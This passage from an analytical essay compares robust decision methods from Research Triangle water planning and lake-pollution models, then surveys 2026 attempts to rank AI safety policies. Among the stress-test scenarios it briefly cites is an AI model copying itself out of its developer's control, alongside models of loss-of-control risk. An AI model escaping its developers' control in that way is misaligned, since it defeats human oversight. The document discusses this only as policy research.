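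The researchers then looked for the highest percentage that a single rule could guarantee on all three criteria. They searched by having a computer check, for a given percentage, whether such a rule exists. The best rule guaranteed 92%. When the seller knew only the lowest and highest amounts that buyers might pay, the best guarantee fell to 58%, while the rule designed for regret guaranteed nothing.

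The result doesn't carry over directly to AI policy. A seller can fine-tune a price or choose among several at random, while a legislature usually has a short list of bills and would find it hard to defend picking one by lottery. Anunrojwong and colleagues also did not test satisficing, and they studied a single seller who wanted only money.

The same calculation is easy to do for the four policies in the illustration. For largest loss, largest regret and average loss, divide the best score on the list by each policy's score. Approval has the best score on the first two and reaches 84% on average loss, so it guarantees 84%. Liability guarantees 67%, disclosure 50% and the pause 40%. On these three criteria, approval is a good compromise. (The percentages depend on where zero is on the loss scale, so they would change if the stakeholders added a constant to their losses.)

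Adding a satisficing criterion can reverse the result. At a threshold of 40, liability passes five cases and approval passes three, so approval's guarantee drops from 84% to 60% of the best score. Liability, still at 67%, becomes the better compromise. At a threshold of 50, approval passes the most cases and keeps its 84% guarantee. Stakeholders who agree to use every criterion still have to decide which criteria to include and where to set the threshold.

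## What happened when rival goals were modelled side by side?

Parties can agree on the criteria and thresholds and still want different plans. This happened among four water utilities that depend on some of the same water in a drought. They are in North Carolina's Research Triangle, the region in the previous section's comparison of regret and satisficing.

### Four utilities and a shared lake

The utilities serve Raleigh, Durham, Cary, Chapel Hill and Carrboro, and together have well over a million customers. Raleigh draws on Falls Lake. Cary has the only municipal intake on Jordan Lake, and the others can buy treated water from Cary when they run short. Planners expected the region's demand to grow by 33% by 2025, the end of the planning period, and none of the utilities could open a new source before then.

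An earlier study had searched for the best plans while varying little besides the weather. *Beyond optimality* (Herman, Zeff and colleagues, 2014) tested those plans in a wider range of futures and found that modest changes in water or economic conditions could make them perform much worse, and that the harm could fall very unevenly on the four utilities. *Reducing regional drought vulnerabilities and multi-city robustness conflicts using many-objective optimization* (Trindade, Reed and colleagues, 2017) then searched over many futures from the start. Trindade's 2019 dissertation, *Advancing Regional Water Supply Portfolio Management and Cooperative Infrastructure Investment Pathways*, includes the 2017 article and gives the details.

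A plan in these studies sets the levels of risk, called triggers, at which each utility acts, along with how much it saves for droughts and how much insurance it buys. Each week, the model simulates the coming year with the river flows of every past year on record. A utility's estimated risk is the share of those simulations in which its reservoirs fall below 20% of capacity. With 50 years of records and a trigger of 5%, for example, the utility would restrict water use or buy water from Cary if its reservoirs fell below 20% in at least three simulations.

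The search had five goals:

- keep reservoirs above 20% of capacity as reliably as possible;
- restrict water use in as few years as possible;
- claim as little of Jordan Lake as possible;
- keep the average yearly cost of managing droughts low;
- keep that cost low even in the worst 1% of cases.

For every goal except the one about Jordan Lake, the search used the worst-off rule, scoring each plan by the utility that did worst. Improving supplies for a utility that was already doing better than its neighbours therefore did not raise a plan's score.

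The utilities set three thresholds: at least 99% reliability, restrictions in no more than 20% of years, and a worst-case cost of no more than 5% of annual revenue. Trindade scored each plan by the domain criterion, which is the share of futures in which a utility met all three. Each of the 10,000 futures had its own values for 13 uncertain factors, such as demand growth and the price of transferred water. Each was run with 1,000 sequences of river flows, making 10 million simulated worlds. The new search could not test every plan in all of them, so it used a sample of 1,000.

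The table shows the highest score that any plan achieved for each utility.

| Utility | Daily demand, 2013 (million gallons) | Expected in 2025 | Best score, earlier search | Best score, search over many futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raleigh | 57.4 | 76.2 | 18% | 59% |
| Durham | 27.5 | 34.9 | 39% | 85% |
| Cary | 23.1 | 34.0 | 86% | 100% |
| Chapel Hill and Carrboro | 8.0 | 9.0 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

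These scores come from different plans, so the utilities can't necessarily achieve them all at once. Plans that were better for Raleigh and Durham were often worse for Cary, because they required more transfers of its water. If no plan satisfies Raleigh in more than 59% of futures, no plan can satisfy all four utilities more often than that. With the earlier plans, the limit was 18%.

The wider search also reduced the conflict. Trindade found four compromise plans that kept every utility close to its own best score, while the best compromise from the earlier search left the region much less robust. Under the new compromises, Raleigh and Durham restrict water use and buy water fairly often, and they set aside substantial sums to pay for this. Cary needs a large share of Jordan Lake but earns money from the transfers.

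The wider search improved the best scores, but its plans had higher average costs and took a larger share of Jordan Lake. Some of that improvement may come from the number of plans, since the wider search produced 2,954 and the earlier one only 84. But the quality of the plans improved too. When Trindade averaged each plan's results over all 10 million worlds and relaxed the reliability threshold from 99% to 98.5%, seven of the new plans met all three thresholds and none of the old ones did. At the original 99%, no plan from either search met all three. Bartholomew and Kwakkel found a similar benefit when they compared three search methods on the polluted lake from earlier sections. Methods that gave robustness a larger role in the search produced more robust solutions.

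Demand growth affected the results more than climate did. Herman and colleagues estimated that slowing demand growth from about 3% a year to 2.4% would make the utilities substantially more robust and reduce tensions between them. In Trindade's tests with growth held at least 20% below the projection, every utility except Raleigh could reach 100%, and several plans took Raleigh above 80%. The studies treated demand growth as part of the future, but the utilities can influence it, so it can also be treated as a policy choice. Slowing it did more for Raleigh than choosing among the original plans could.

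### When a partner leaves the plan

These scores assume all four utilities follow the plan. *Navigating Regional Robustness Conflicts By Discovering Cooperative Safe Operating Spaces* warns that regional plans may be vulnerable if one partner stops cooperating or departs from the agreed actions.

Raleigh and Durham both buy water from Cary through pipes with limited capacity. If Durham lowered its trigger and started buying earlier in a drought, less water might be available when Raleigh needed it. Durham would then be safer but Raleigh less safe, even though the plan had looked good for both cities.

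In *Advancing Regional Water Supply Management and Infrastructure Investment Pathways*, Gold, Reed and colleagues argue that a successful plan must balance the partners' interests fairly and account for the power they have over each other. Raleigh uses more than twice as much water as Cary, but Cary controls the intake. Cary also does fairly well under many plans, so it has less to lose if cooperation fails. As in the earlier bargaining example, a party that can manage without a deal is in a strong position to set its terms.

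Agreements can cause trouble even when everyone honours them. In *Impact of inter-utility agreements on cooperative regional water infrastructure investment*, Gorelick, Gold and colleagues point out that sharing infrastructure can reduce costs, but unexpected changes in demand or water availability can leave partners with supply and financial problems. Lau, Reed and Gold (2026) go further in *Accounting for human implementation uncertainties* and build uncertainty about how people will carry out a plan into the search for plans.

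In the illustrative table of AI policies, the pause has a loss of only 20 for C in future 2, but that assumes all developers stop training. If one kept training in secret, C's loss could be much higher, while G would still lose most of the benefits that the pause delayed.

### Three worldviews, one lake

The North Carolina utilities competed for water but measured success in the same way. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, studied a harder case, in which the parties disagree about what the problem is. They used a new version of the polluted-lake model that Singh and colleagues had studied to compare three worldviews, defining a worldview as "a correlated set of values, beliefs, and policy preferences".

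The worldviews come from cultural theory, which anthropologists use to connect people's views of nature with their views of how society should work. Egalitarians think nature is fragile and want strict protection. Hierarchists think experts can manage nature within limits. Individualists expect nature to recover from most disturbances and want people to be free to trade and build. The study leaves out the theory's fourth worldview, fatalism.

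A worldview changes three parts of the model: the numbers that describe the lake and the economy, the kind of regulation available, and the goals. The possible goals include a healthy lake, total economic output, employment and equality. Regulation can be fixed at one level, or it can adapt according to this formula:

regulation = *b* × (*x* − *x*\*) + *c* × *W*

Here *x* is the current pollution, *x*\* is the target, and *W* is a warning that pollution is approaching the level at which the lake would tip. *b* and *c* determine how strongly regulation responds to pollution above the target and to the warning, respectively. With invented values of *b* = 2 and *x*\* = 0.3, and no warning, pollution of 0.5 leads to regulation of 0.4. When pollution falls to 0.3, regulation falls to zero. The hierarchist and individualist versions use this adaptive rule, and the fixed level suits the egalitarian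 preference for firm protection.

Lempert and Turner find good strategies for each worldview separately, then evaluate them from the standpoint of the other two. They call the results a utopia-dystopia matrix. A utopia is a cell in which people get the strategy they wanted in the world they expected. A dystopia is a cell in which one group's strategy is used in the world another group expected and judged by that other group's goals. The table uses cultural theory's account of the three worldviews to describe what each cell tests.

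| Strategy designed for | In the egalitarians' world | In the hierarchists' world | In the individualists' world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarians | Utopia: firm limits protect a fragile lake | Whether firm limits are too rigid for a lake that experts could manage | Whether firm limits sacrifice income to protect a lake that would have recovered |
| Hierarchists | Whether managers react too late to save a fragile lake | Utopia: managers adjust the rules in time | Whether managers impose more control than the lake needs |
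| Individualists | Whether growth pushes the lake past its tipping point | Whether light rules respond too weakly to warnings | Utopia: the economy grows and the lake recovers |

Each cell contains a range of results because every worldview has several goals and the search can find many good strategies for it. Cells on opposite sides of the diagonal can differ greatly. If individualists mistake a fragile lake for a resilient one, the community may lose the lake, whereas the opposite mistake by egalitarians costs the community income it could have earned.

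### What the matrix leaves out

The invented table of AI policies illustrates how such a matrix works. Suppose C expects AI to be hard to control (future 2), while H and G expect it to be easy (future 1). Each stakeholder then prefers the policy with the lowest loss in the column for the future they expect.

| Policy (illustration only) | C in future 2 | H in future 1 | G in future 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
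| Pause (C's favourite) | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Liability for present harms (H's favourite) | 65 | 20 | 25 |
| Disclosure (G's favourite) | 80 | 50 | 5 |
| Approval before release (nobody's favourite) | 45 | 45 | 35 |

The matrix consists of the first three rows, which show the stakeholders' favourite policies. Each of these policies leaves somebody with a loss of at least 65, so a negotiator who looked only at those rows might conclude that no acceptable compromise exists. Approval never causes a loss above 45, but it is missing from the matrix because no stakeholder would have chosen it.

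Lempert and Turner therefore use the matrix to redefine the problem and search again, this time for adaptive strategies that are consistent with each worldview independently. Supporters of such a strategy don't have to agree on why it is good. An adaptive rule is a natural candidate because its strictness depends on what happens to the lake. People who think the lake will recover can expect light regulation, and those who foresee trouble can expect the rule to tighten.

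As with Amy and Bob's duel, though, each side may support the rule only because it expects a particular future. In the illustration, if everyone accepts losses of up to 45, approval satisfies all three stakeholders in the futures they expect. But if C is right that AI is hard to control, H loses 50 under approval, which is more than H accepts. Negotiators should therefore also test a compromise in futures its supporters don't expect.

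The matrix also combines disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. The pause has a regret of 0 for C in future 2 and 75 for G in future 1. Changing only the future would leave C's regret at 0, while changing only the loss definition would raise it to 40, G's regret in future 2. Most of this conflict would therefore remain even if C and G agreed about how hard AI is to control.

### Whose worldviews?

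Lempert and Turner took the worldviews they modelled from a theory instead of from people. Stern (2021), in *On Modeling Worldviews in Quantitative Decision Support*, argues that analysts should first ask stakeholders what concerns them about the decision and then build models that address those concerns. Stern thinks this is more likely to make deliberation both competent and legitimate. The objection also applies to C, H and G, whom an analyst could easily invent without speaking to anyone. A union that fears both job losses and uncontrollable AI, for example, would not fit into any one of the three columns.

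A project in a small Italian town suggests that the two approaches can be combined. Linnerooth-Bayer (2021), in *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, describes a three-year process to reduce the risk of landslides there. Researchers conducted 43 interviews and grouped the views they heard into three narratives:

- People have overdeveloped the mountain, and the town should turn to natural measures, such as parks, hiking trails and organic gardens.
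- Heavier rainfall is the main problem, and the town needs concrete barriers and holding ponds to keep residents safe.
- Money is limited, so cost-benefit analysis should guide spending, even if it means moving a few homes out of the most dangerous areas.

The narratives roughly matched the egalitarian, hierarchist and individualist worldviews, although many people held a mixture of them. Participants chose the narrative closest to their own view and rewrote it until it suited the group. Each group worked separately with technical experts to design its preferred strategy. The groups then negotiated a shared package of measures.

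Linnerooth-Bayer thinks it matters that nobody had to give up a worldview to take part. People may change their minds during a discussion, then change back when they return to their colleagues and allies. She compares them to Toad in *The Wind in the Willows*, who promises his friends to reform, then answers "O, yes, yes, in there" when they later remind him. A compromise that lets each group keep its own reasons may last longer than a consensus that existed only in the meeting room.

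This is a good argument for keeping C, H and G separate instead of averaging them into a single definition of loss. It is weaker evidence for the matrix, because the Italian groups reached their compromise without one. Linnerooth-Bayer says Lempert and Turner's method could have been quite helpful in the final negotiation, but also asks whether its sophistication might keep some people from participating. Stern is similarly concerned that a more complex model may be less accessible and harder to trust.

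A group may have a right to its own values, but a model that includes every factual belief could end up representing the views of people who reject well-established science. Lempert and Turner recognise that facilitators will have to decide how far a worldview can depart from current evidence before they exclude it. That decision would be especially contentious for AI, because experts disagree about the basic risks.

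### From three worldviews to 49 personas

Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte (2023), in *Value personas based quantitative decision support*, address a different problem, that three worldviews are very coarse. They replace them with 49 "value personas", each combining low, medium or high levels of four values from psychological research: accumulating resources, protecting nature, following rules and seeking change. Accumulating resources conflicts with protecting nature, and following rules conflicts with seeking change, so the two values in each pair can't both be high or both be low. That leaves seven combinations for each pair, and 7 × 7 = 49 personas.

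Formulas then turn the values into a version of the lake problem. For example, a persona's preference for fixed regulation is

μ = 0.5 − 0.25 × (seeking change) + 0.25 × (protecting nature)

where low, medium and high count as −1, 0 and 1. Someone who strongly wants to protect nature and dislikes change gets μ = 1, which means fixed regulation. Someone with the opposite values gets μ = 0, which means adaptive regulation. Everyone else gets a mixture. This allows an analyst to see what happens when one value changes slightly, which is impossible with three fixed worldviews.

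Every persona with fully fixed regulation had very poor economic results, and no persona with fully adaptive regulation did. This doesn't show that adaptive rules are better, because the personas that care strongly about nature are also modelled with a more fragile lake, where strict limits on pollution hold the economy back. Schönwandt and colleagues recognise this connection. The scoring of goals may also contribute to the poor results. For one persona with fixed regulation, their formula gives total output only about 7% of the weight. They ignore most goals weighted below 10%, so they didn't include increasing output as a goal in the search for that persona's strategy.

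The study also raises doubts about how stable these results are. When Schönwandt and colleagues recreated Lempert and Turner's three worldviews with the same parameters, they found only one good egalitarian strategy, whereas the original study had found several. Economic output ranged from 380 to 500, compared with 350 to 530 in the original. They used different optimization software and didn't know the original random seed. Like Lempert and Turner, they stopped each search after 10,000 iterations, although their own tests suggested that at least 20,000 were advisable and that some searches needed about 80,000. Some of the differences between worldviews could therefore come from unfinished searches.

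More personas also make the results harder to discuss. A matrix for three worldviews has nine cells, while one for 49 personas would have 2,401. The best strategies for different personas were often far apart, so the added detail revealed no obvious compromise. The researchers, not the public, decided how strongly each value relates to each goal. Stern's objection applies as much to 49 invented personas as to three.

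A more modest use of these methods is to make people's beliefs explicit without trying to represent everything about them. *Beliefs, Needs, and Participation* (2023), a RAND dissertation, did this for carbon taxes and adaptation to rising seas. It found that doing so made it possible to compare options in socially contentious policy areas.

### What is different about AI

The four utilities in the North Carolina studies are real organisations, but they had the same definition of success. The lake study has parties with rival definitions, but they exist only in a model. The Italian project brought together real people with rival definitions, but it didn't use the matrix to find a compromise. AI safety policy would require finding a compromise between real parties with rival definitions, and it is harder in three other ways.

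The utilities can all measure their losses in the same units, such as missed reliability, years with restrictions and percentage of revenue, and one can pay another for water. C, H and G have no common measure of their losses, and paying H for a delay in dealing with discrimination would not necessarily make the delay acceptable.

The utilities' engineers can also check simulated reservoir levels against decades of measured flows and replace assumptions that don't fit. Nobody has a comparable record of how an approval scheme or a pause affects the chance of losing control of advanced AI. A simulation of AI policies would be more like the lake model, where much of the result depends on what the modeller assumes about the tipping point.

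Finally, a water utility can usually recover from a bad year. Rain refills the reservoirs, and savings or insurance can cover lost revenue. Raleigh might accept a plan that meets its thresholds in only 59% of simulated futures, because failing could mean just restricting water use in 21% of years instead of 20%. If failing meant that people permanently lost control of AI, hardly anyone would accept a policy with the same score.

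## Has anyone ranked AI policies this way?

No published study appears to have ranked AI safety policies by regret or satisficing across opposed groups' definitions of loss. Several projects from 2026 do part of this. One scores policies against competing goals but hardly varies its assumptions about the future. Another tests policies against two limits at once but considers only one kind of catastrophe. The rest mostly offer expert judgement or plans for models that nobody has built.

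### Packages of media policies

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) looks for packages of measures against three harms that generative AI could cause through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public proposed the measures in an earlier study. Each specifies who should act and how, for example that news publishers should disclose any use of AI in their stories. Each measure can be included or left out, so the 31 measures against political manipulation alone allow more than 2 billion packages.

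Every package gets a score:

score = α × (harm reduction) − β × (cost) + γ × (public priority)

To estimate harm reduction, the researchers start with three short stories about the harm, set in the United States about five years from now. A language model rewrites each story as if the package were in force. A model that imitates lay raters then scores both versions from 1 to 5 for severity and magnitude (how many people the harm affects). The fall in severity counts for 65% of harm reduction and the fall in magnitude for 35%.

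The four researchers estimated costs themselves. Each rated every measure's cost from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and any one of them could declare a measure nonviable. A package's cost is the sum of these ratings. Public priority is based on ratings by lay people, who rated how much they agreed with each measure and how urgent it was. A measure's priority is its agreement rating multiplied by its urgency rating, and a package's priority is the average across its measures.

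The search used a genetic algorithm, which scores a batch of random packages, combines parts of the better ones, makes a few random changes and repeats until the results stop improving. It finds good packages but can miss the best one. The table gives the results for different weights, averaged over the three harms.

| Harm weight (α) | Cost weight (β) | Public weight (γ) | Measures chosen, average (range) | Fall in severity | Fall in magnitude |
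|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 (1–2) | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 (7–15) | 1.76 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 (3–8) | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 (2–4) | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 7 (3–13) | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 (1–2) | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 (1–2) | 1.42 | 1.24 |

With equal weights, the search chose only one or two measures, partly because of how the formula scores packages. Cost is a sum, so every extra measure adds to it. Public priority is an average, so an extra measure lowers it unless the public likes that measure at least as much as the rest of the package. When all the weight was on harm reduction, extra measures carried no penalty, and the search chose 11 on average. The researchers judged some of these nonviable, such as a government ban on using AI to misrepresent the facts. When cost had no weight, 67% of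 runs chose at least one nonviable measure.

Eleven measures reduced severity by only about half a point more than one measure did. The first measure may account for most of the reduction, or the language model may write a happier story whenever the prompt mentions a policy, almost regardless of which policy it is. Barnett and colleagues stress that they measure perceived harm reduction, and they want policymakers to test promising packages by other means.

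### An average of people who disagree

The lay raters hardly agreed. In the earlier data, six or seven people rated each of 234 stories, and their average agreement was 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement. Barnett and colleagues therefore collected more ratings for 18 stories about the three harms. They had 109 people in the United States rate six stories each, which gave about 36 ratings per story.

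Averages are more reliable with more raters. If 0.07 can be treated as the correlation between two raters, the standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.35 for the average of seven people and 0.73 for the average of 36. The language model's severity scores correlated at 0.79 with the human ratings of those 18 stories, so it seems able to imitate the average human rating fairly well.

But the average can be steady even when raters disagree about what counts as loss. If half the raters consider a story very serious and half consider it trivial, the average describes neither group. Barnett and colleagues compared raters by gender, race and age and found no major differences. They did not compare people who fear different things from AI, and a ranking for C, H and G would need that comparison.

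The simulation also averages over harms. When Barnett and colleagues searched for one package against all three harms, using equal weights, the search selected about 8 of the 62 measures. Of these, 73% came from the list for political manipulation and only two from the list for unemployment. They suggest that some remedies for unemployment, such as those involving unions, may be too specialized to help with the other harms. Someone whose main concern is lost work could reasonably object to this result. The researchers propose that later versions could minimize the harm to whoever is worst off, which would bring their method closer to the worst-off rule.

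C and G are almost absent from this exercise. None of the three harms involves losing control of AI, and "cost" means the burden on whoever has to act, so it leaves out benefits the public would lose. All the stories are set about five years ahead in one country. The method therefore shows how a ranking responds to different priorities, but not how it would hold up if AI developed unexpectedly.

### Weights first or tradeoffs first?

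Harm reduction, cost and public priority are measured in different units, so Barnett and colleagues convert them to z-scores. They generate 1,000 random packages for each harm and rescale each component to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This is the equal-spread method described earlier, applied to goals instead of people.

"Equal weights" therefore means that one standard deviation of harm reduction is worth one standard deviation of cost. Suppose, to invent numbers, that these are 0.2 points of harm reduction and 4 points of cost. Reducing harm by 0.2 points would then offset the cost of two extra measures of moderate cost. Like the stakeholders' losses earlier, this rate depends on which options are on the list.

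Water planners usually show people the tradeoffs before asking them to choose. Barnett and colleagues deliberately reverse that order. They want users to state their priorities openly at the start, for instance by giving expert opinion more weight than public opinion, instead of picking a favourite from a finished list. This makes officials more accountable, but it assumes they know what their weights imply. Bonham's work on the Colorado River gave reasons to doubt whether they do.

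Fixing weights can also hide compromises. Suppose three packages score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on two goals. The third is in the Pareto set because neither of the others beats it on both goals. But no pair of weights ranks it first, because its weighted average is always 4 and one of the other two always averages at least 5. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a single score can miss such options.

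Trying several sets of weights gives a rough test of robustness. A measure requiring technology companies to be open about how they collect and use data appeared in 69% of the final packages for addressing political manipulation. That figure resembles a domain criterion, except that it counts runs under different weights instead of futures. It still depends on one set of cost ratings and one imitation of the average rater.

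### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) is the closest work on uncertain futures. It presents an economic model of a company that divides its computing power among customers, research to make AI more capable, and research to make it safer. Nobody knows how productive the safety research will be. Gan compares six rules for slowing development, including two kinds of pause, minimum shares of computing power for safety, and a cap on risk.

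In the model, the monthly risk of an irreversible loss of control must stay below a ceiling, and no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot take the lead. A rule guarantees both limits if it meets them at every level of productivity the regulator cannot rule out. This is satisficing with two thresholds, with each level of productivity as a possible future. Ranking the rules by the lowest productivity they can tolerate would be a form of info-gap analysis.

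In Gan's main scenario, the most advanced model's risk without protection would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, a company that spent all its computing power on safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17.2 months in total. It has 18 months of development at full speed plus 12 months of permitted delay, or 30 months. It can stay within both the risk ceiling and the delay limit only if safety research is at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or 57%, as productive as assumed.

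One plan comes fairly close to that minimum. The company first puts everything into safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Its computing power has grown in the meantime, so the same development uses a smaller share of it and leaves more for safety. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but all of it over the first two. If G would accept losing up to a fifth of that value, the plan is acceptable when measured over five years but not over the first two.

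Gan reports risk and lost services separately, without converting one into the other, which suits a dispute between C and G. However, the model does not include H, and none of the six rules resembles disclosure or liability. The inputs are also judgements. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same example, cautions that its numbers "are not estimates", and also tries a 25% chance of catastrophe.

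Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, prove a more general result about worst cases. They show that a regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far a company can scale up a technology in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives. The guarantee covers all the ways the company might learn about the technology and all the preferences the company could have in their model. But the model gives society a single measure of gain and loss, so the proof does not cover people who disagree about harm.

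### Stress tests without numbers

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the most direct case for bringing the planners' methods to AI companies. The leading developers publish safety policies that commit them to strengthening safeguards or withholding a model if tests reveal certain dangerous abilities. Mengesha argues that these policies focus on how one company can prevent harm and give little guidance on what everyone should do if prevention fails. Robust Decision Making could test the policies against hundreds of futures and show where they fail.

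Some of Mengesha's examples fall between the categories that companies use. A cyberattack might disable the safety systems of a biology laboratory. A model might copy itself out of a company's control but fail to improve itself, leaving it unclear how dangerous this is. Vulnerable people might suffer psychological harm after using a chatbot for a long time. H and C would each worry about at least one of these examples.

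Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of such scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and companies might forfeit a bond if they failed to act as promised. These filings would help an analyst describe the rows of a policy table accurately, but the analyst would still need to find the losses elsewhere, since Mengesha does not calculate any.

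RAND has applied similar reasoning to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to favour measures that are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through an unexpected technology. Their examples are technical expertise, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, tracking of capabilities and forums for international coordination. They class aggressive near-term safety requirements separately, as measures that make sense only if powerful AI is close.

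A measure can help in every scenario and still be inadequate in some. In the invented table, disclosure might reduce C's losses somewhat compared with doing nothing, whether AI is easy or hard to control, but C still loses 80 points if it is hard to control. Measures that help in all scenarios also tend to face little opposition, so the advice, though sensible, does little to settle the argument over pauses and licences.

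Sarma and colleagues say they do not prescribe which values to prioritize. They note that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still choose differently. But they intend their framework to help secure the benefits of American leadership in AI, which not every stakeholder would count as a gain.

Two other RAND publications explore the future through discussion, and neither produces a table of results that could be ranked. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 participants responded to the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues for measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes.

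### Asking experts and scoring texts

Expert panels come closer to a ranking. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures in three rounds during January and February 2025. The experts thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising. They thought mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors were the least promising. They were not very optimistic about most of the categories, and by the end they had become more sceptical that the measures were feasible.

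The panel considered only catastrophic harm, so its results are relevant mainly to C's concerns. The results also depend on politics, since a strict rule might rank low either because experts think it would work badly or because they doubt that the federal government would adopt it. Dropping a policy as infeasible can also reorder the others under minimax regret, as dropping the pause did in the illustration. The experts answered before California and New York passed the laws described earlier.

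*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a much larger panel, but to rank risks rather than mitigations. It calls for a separate study of how effective and practical different mitigations would be. For disagreements its own method could not resolve, it suggests adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design research together. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used a two-round "Policy Delphi" with 29 European experts to bring out conflicts between their views instead of seeking consensus. That approach is a better starting point when stakeholders disagree about what counts as harm, though the study did not try to rank policies.

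Some newer tools compare policies on a larger scale but measure something other than harm. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, score texts on five attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. The scores show how much a bill emphasises each subject, and Carvão and colleagues state clearly that they do not assess effectiveness. A badly designed law that discusses discrimination at length could therefore score well on civil rights without protecting anyone. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates the feasibility of 20 ways of governing deployed AI systems under four arrangements, including domestic law and self-regulation. These arrangements are meant to be combined, so they are not futures in the sense used here.

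*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses language models to forecast whether a policy will pass and which groups will gain or lose. Asking a model to play the different parties separately gave worse forecasts than a single prompt with concrete precedents. Predicting events is different from reporting people's values, but this result doesn't support using a chatbot in place of real stakeholders to produce C, H and G.

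### Proposals to build a model

People have been suggesting applying the planners' methods more fully for several years. *Rebooting AI Governance* (2023), a forum post, proposed simulating developers, regulators and the public, then searching for policies that perform well across tens of thousands of scenarios. It sketched one model of fairness and another of existential risk, and listed possible measures of success, including equity, safety and the cost of compliance. A reader's comment on the post pointed to a related project, MTAIR, which planned to turn a map of hypotheses about AI into a model that could estimate how likely a given approach was to prevent a catastrophe. Such a model would be useful to C, but less so to stakeholders with other concerns.

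Three years later, Drescher (2026) made a similar proposal in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* and was "not aware of anyone doing this for AI governance". Drescher suggested that a small team could build an open model with existing software and adapt it for policy organisations. The team would simulate many combinations of events, such as a blockade of Taiwan followed by different responses from chipmakers and governments, to find the conditions in which an organisation's plans fail.

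Drescher also warns that organisations relying on the same model may all make the same mistake, and that AI companies could use a public copy to predict and outmanoeuvre them. Policy organisations may also lack the time to use it. The proposal is mainly meant to help groups that already want AI regulation prepare for surprises, so ranking policies across opposed definitions of harm would require further work.

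*Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*, by Jonas, Echo and colleagues, describes a planned simulation that would produce robustness scores and tables of benefits and harms for different parts of the population. These are close to the outputs a ranking would need, but the project's description lists them as goals and reports no results.

### The missing model and the missing answers

Climate research includes a complete application of this approach. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes a 2012 study by Iverson that applied minimax regret to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and climate. The study varied both physical uncertainties and the weight placed on environmental or growth objectives. Economists dispute many of DICE's assumptions, but the model connects a policy to emissions, emissions to warming, and warming to economic damage.

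AI policy has no comparable chain that covers several kinds of harm. Assessing liability for biased hiring systems would require estimating how many employers would change their software, how many applicants would benefit, how much the rule would delay useful products, and whether it would draw effort away from preventing a loss of control. Futures in which AI is easier or harder to control would each need separate estimates. Gan's model might supply rough entries for C and G under a pause, and a simulation like that of Barnett and colleagues might suggest some of H's losses under disclosure, but most of the 24 numbers in the illustrative table would still be guesses.

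Researchers have asked lay raters to score the severity of stories, and experts to judge risks and legal measures. The other gap is that none of these studies recruited groups with opposed views of harm, showed them the same outcomes, and asked each group to state its losses and the largest loss it would accept. Sarma and colleagues recommend finding out whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. A study of opposed groups would help to find this out for stakeholders too.

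This second gap looks much easier to close. Barnett and colleagues paid their 109 raters $3 each, or about $330, while a single run of their simulation cost between $60 and $180. Recruiting representative groups and explaining the outcomes properly would cost far more, but it could be done before anyone builds a reliable model of AI and society.

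## Which tradeoffs between AI safety policies do the metrics expose?

We can identify what a particular policy choice depends on without a complete model of AI and society. Legislators and AI companies now face at least four choices: whether to slow the training of new models, whether to require developers to get approval before release, whether to let them publish models that anyone can download, and how to divide effort between present harms and possible catastrophes. The evidence on what each side stands to lose is uneven, and there is hardly any for some of the losses.

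### Slowing the training of new models

In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei's announcement of a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He added that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone the training further if needed.

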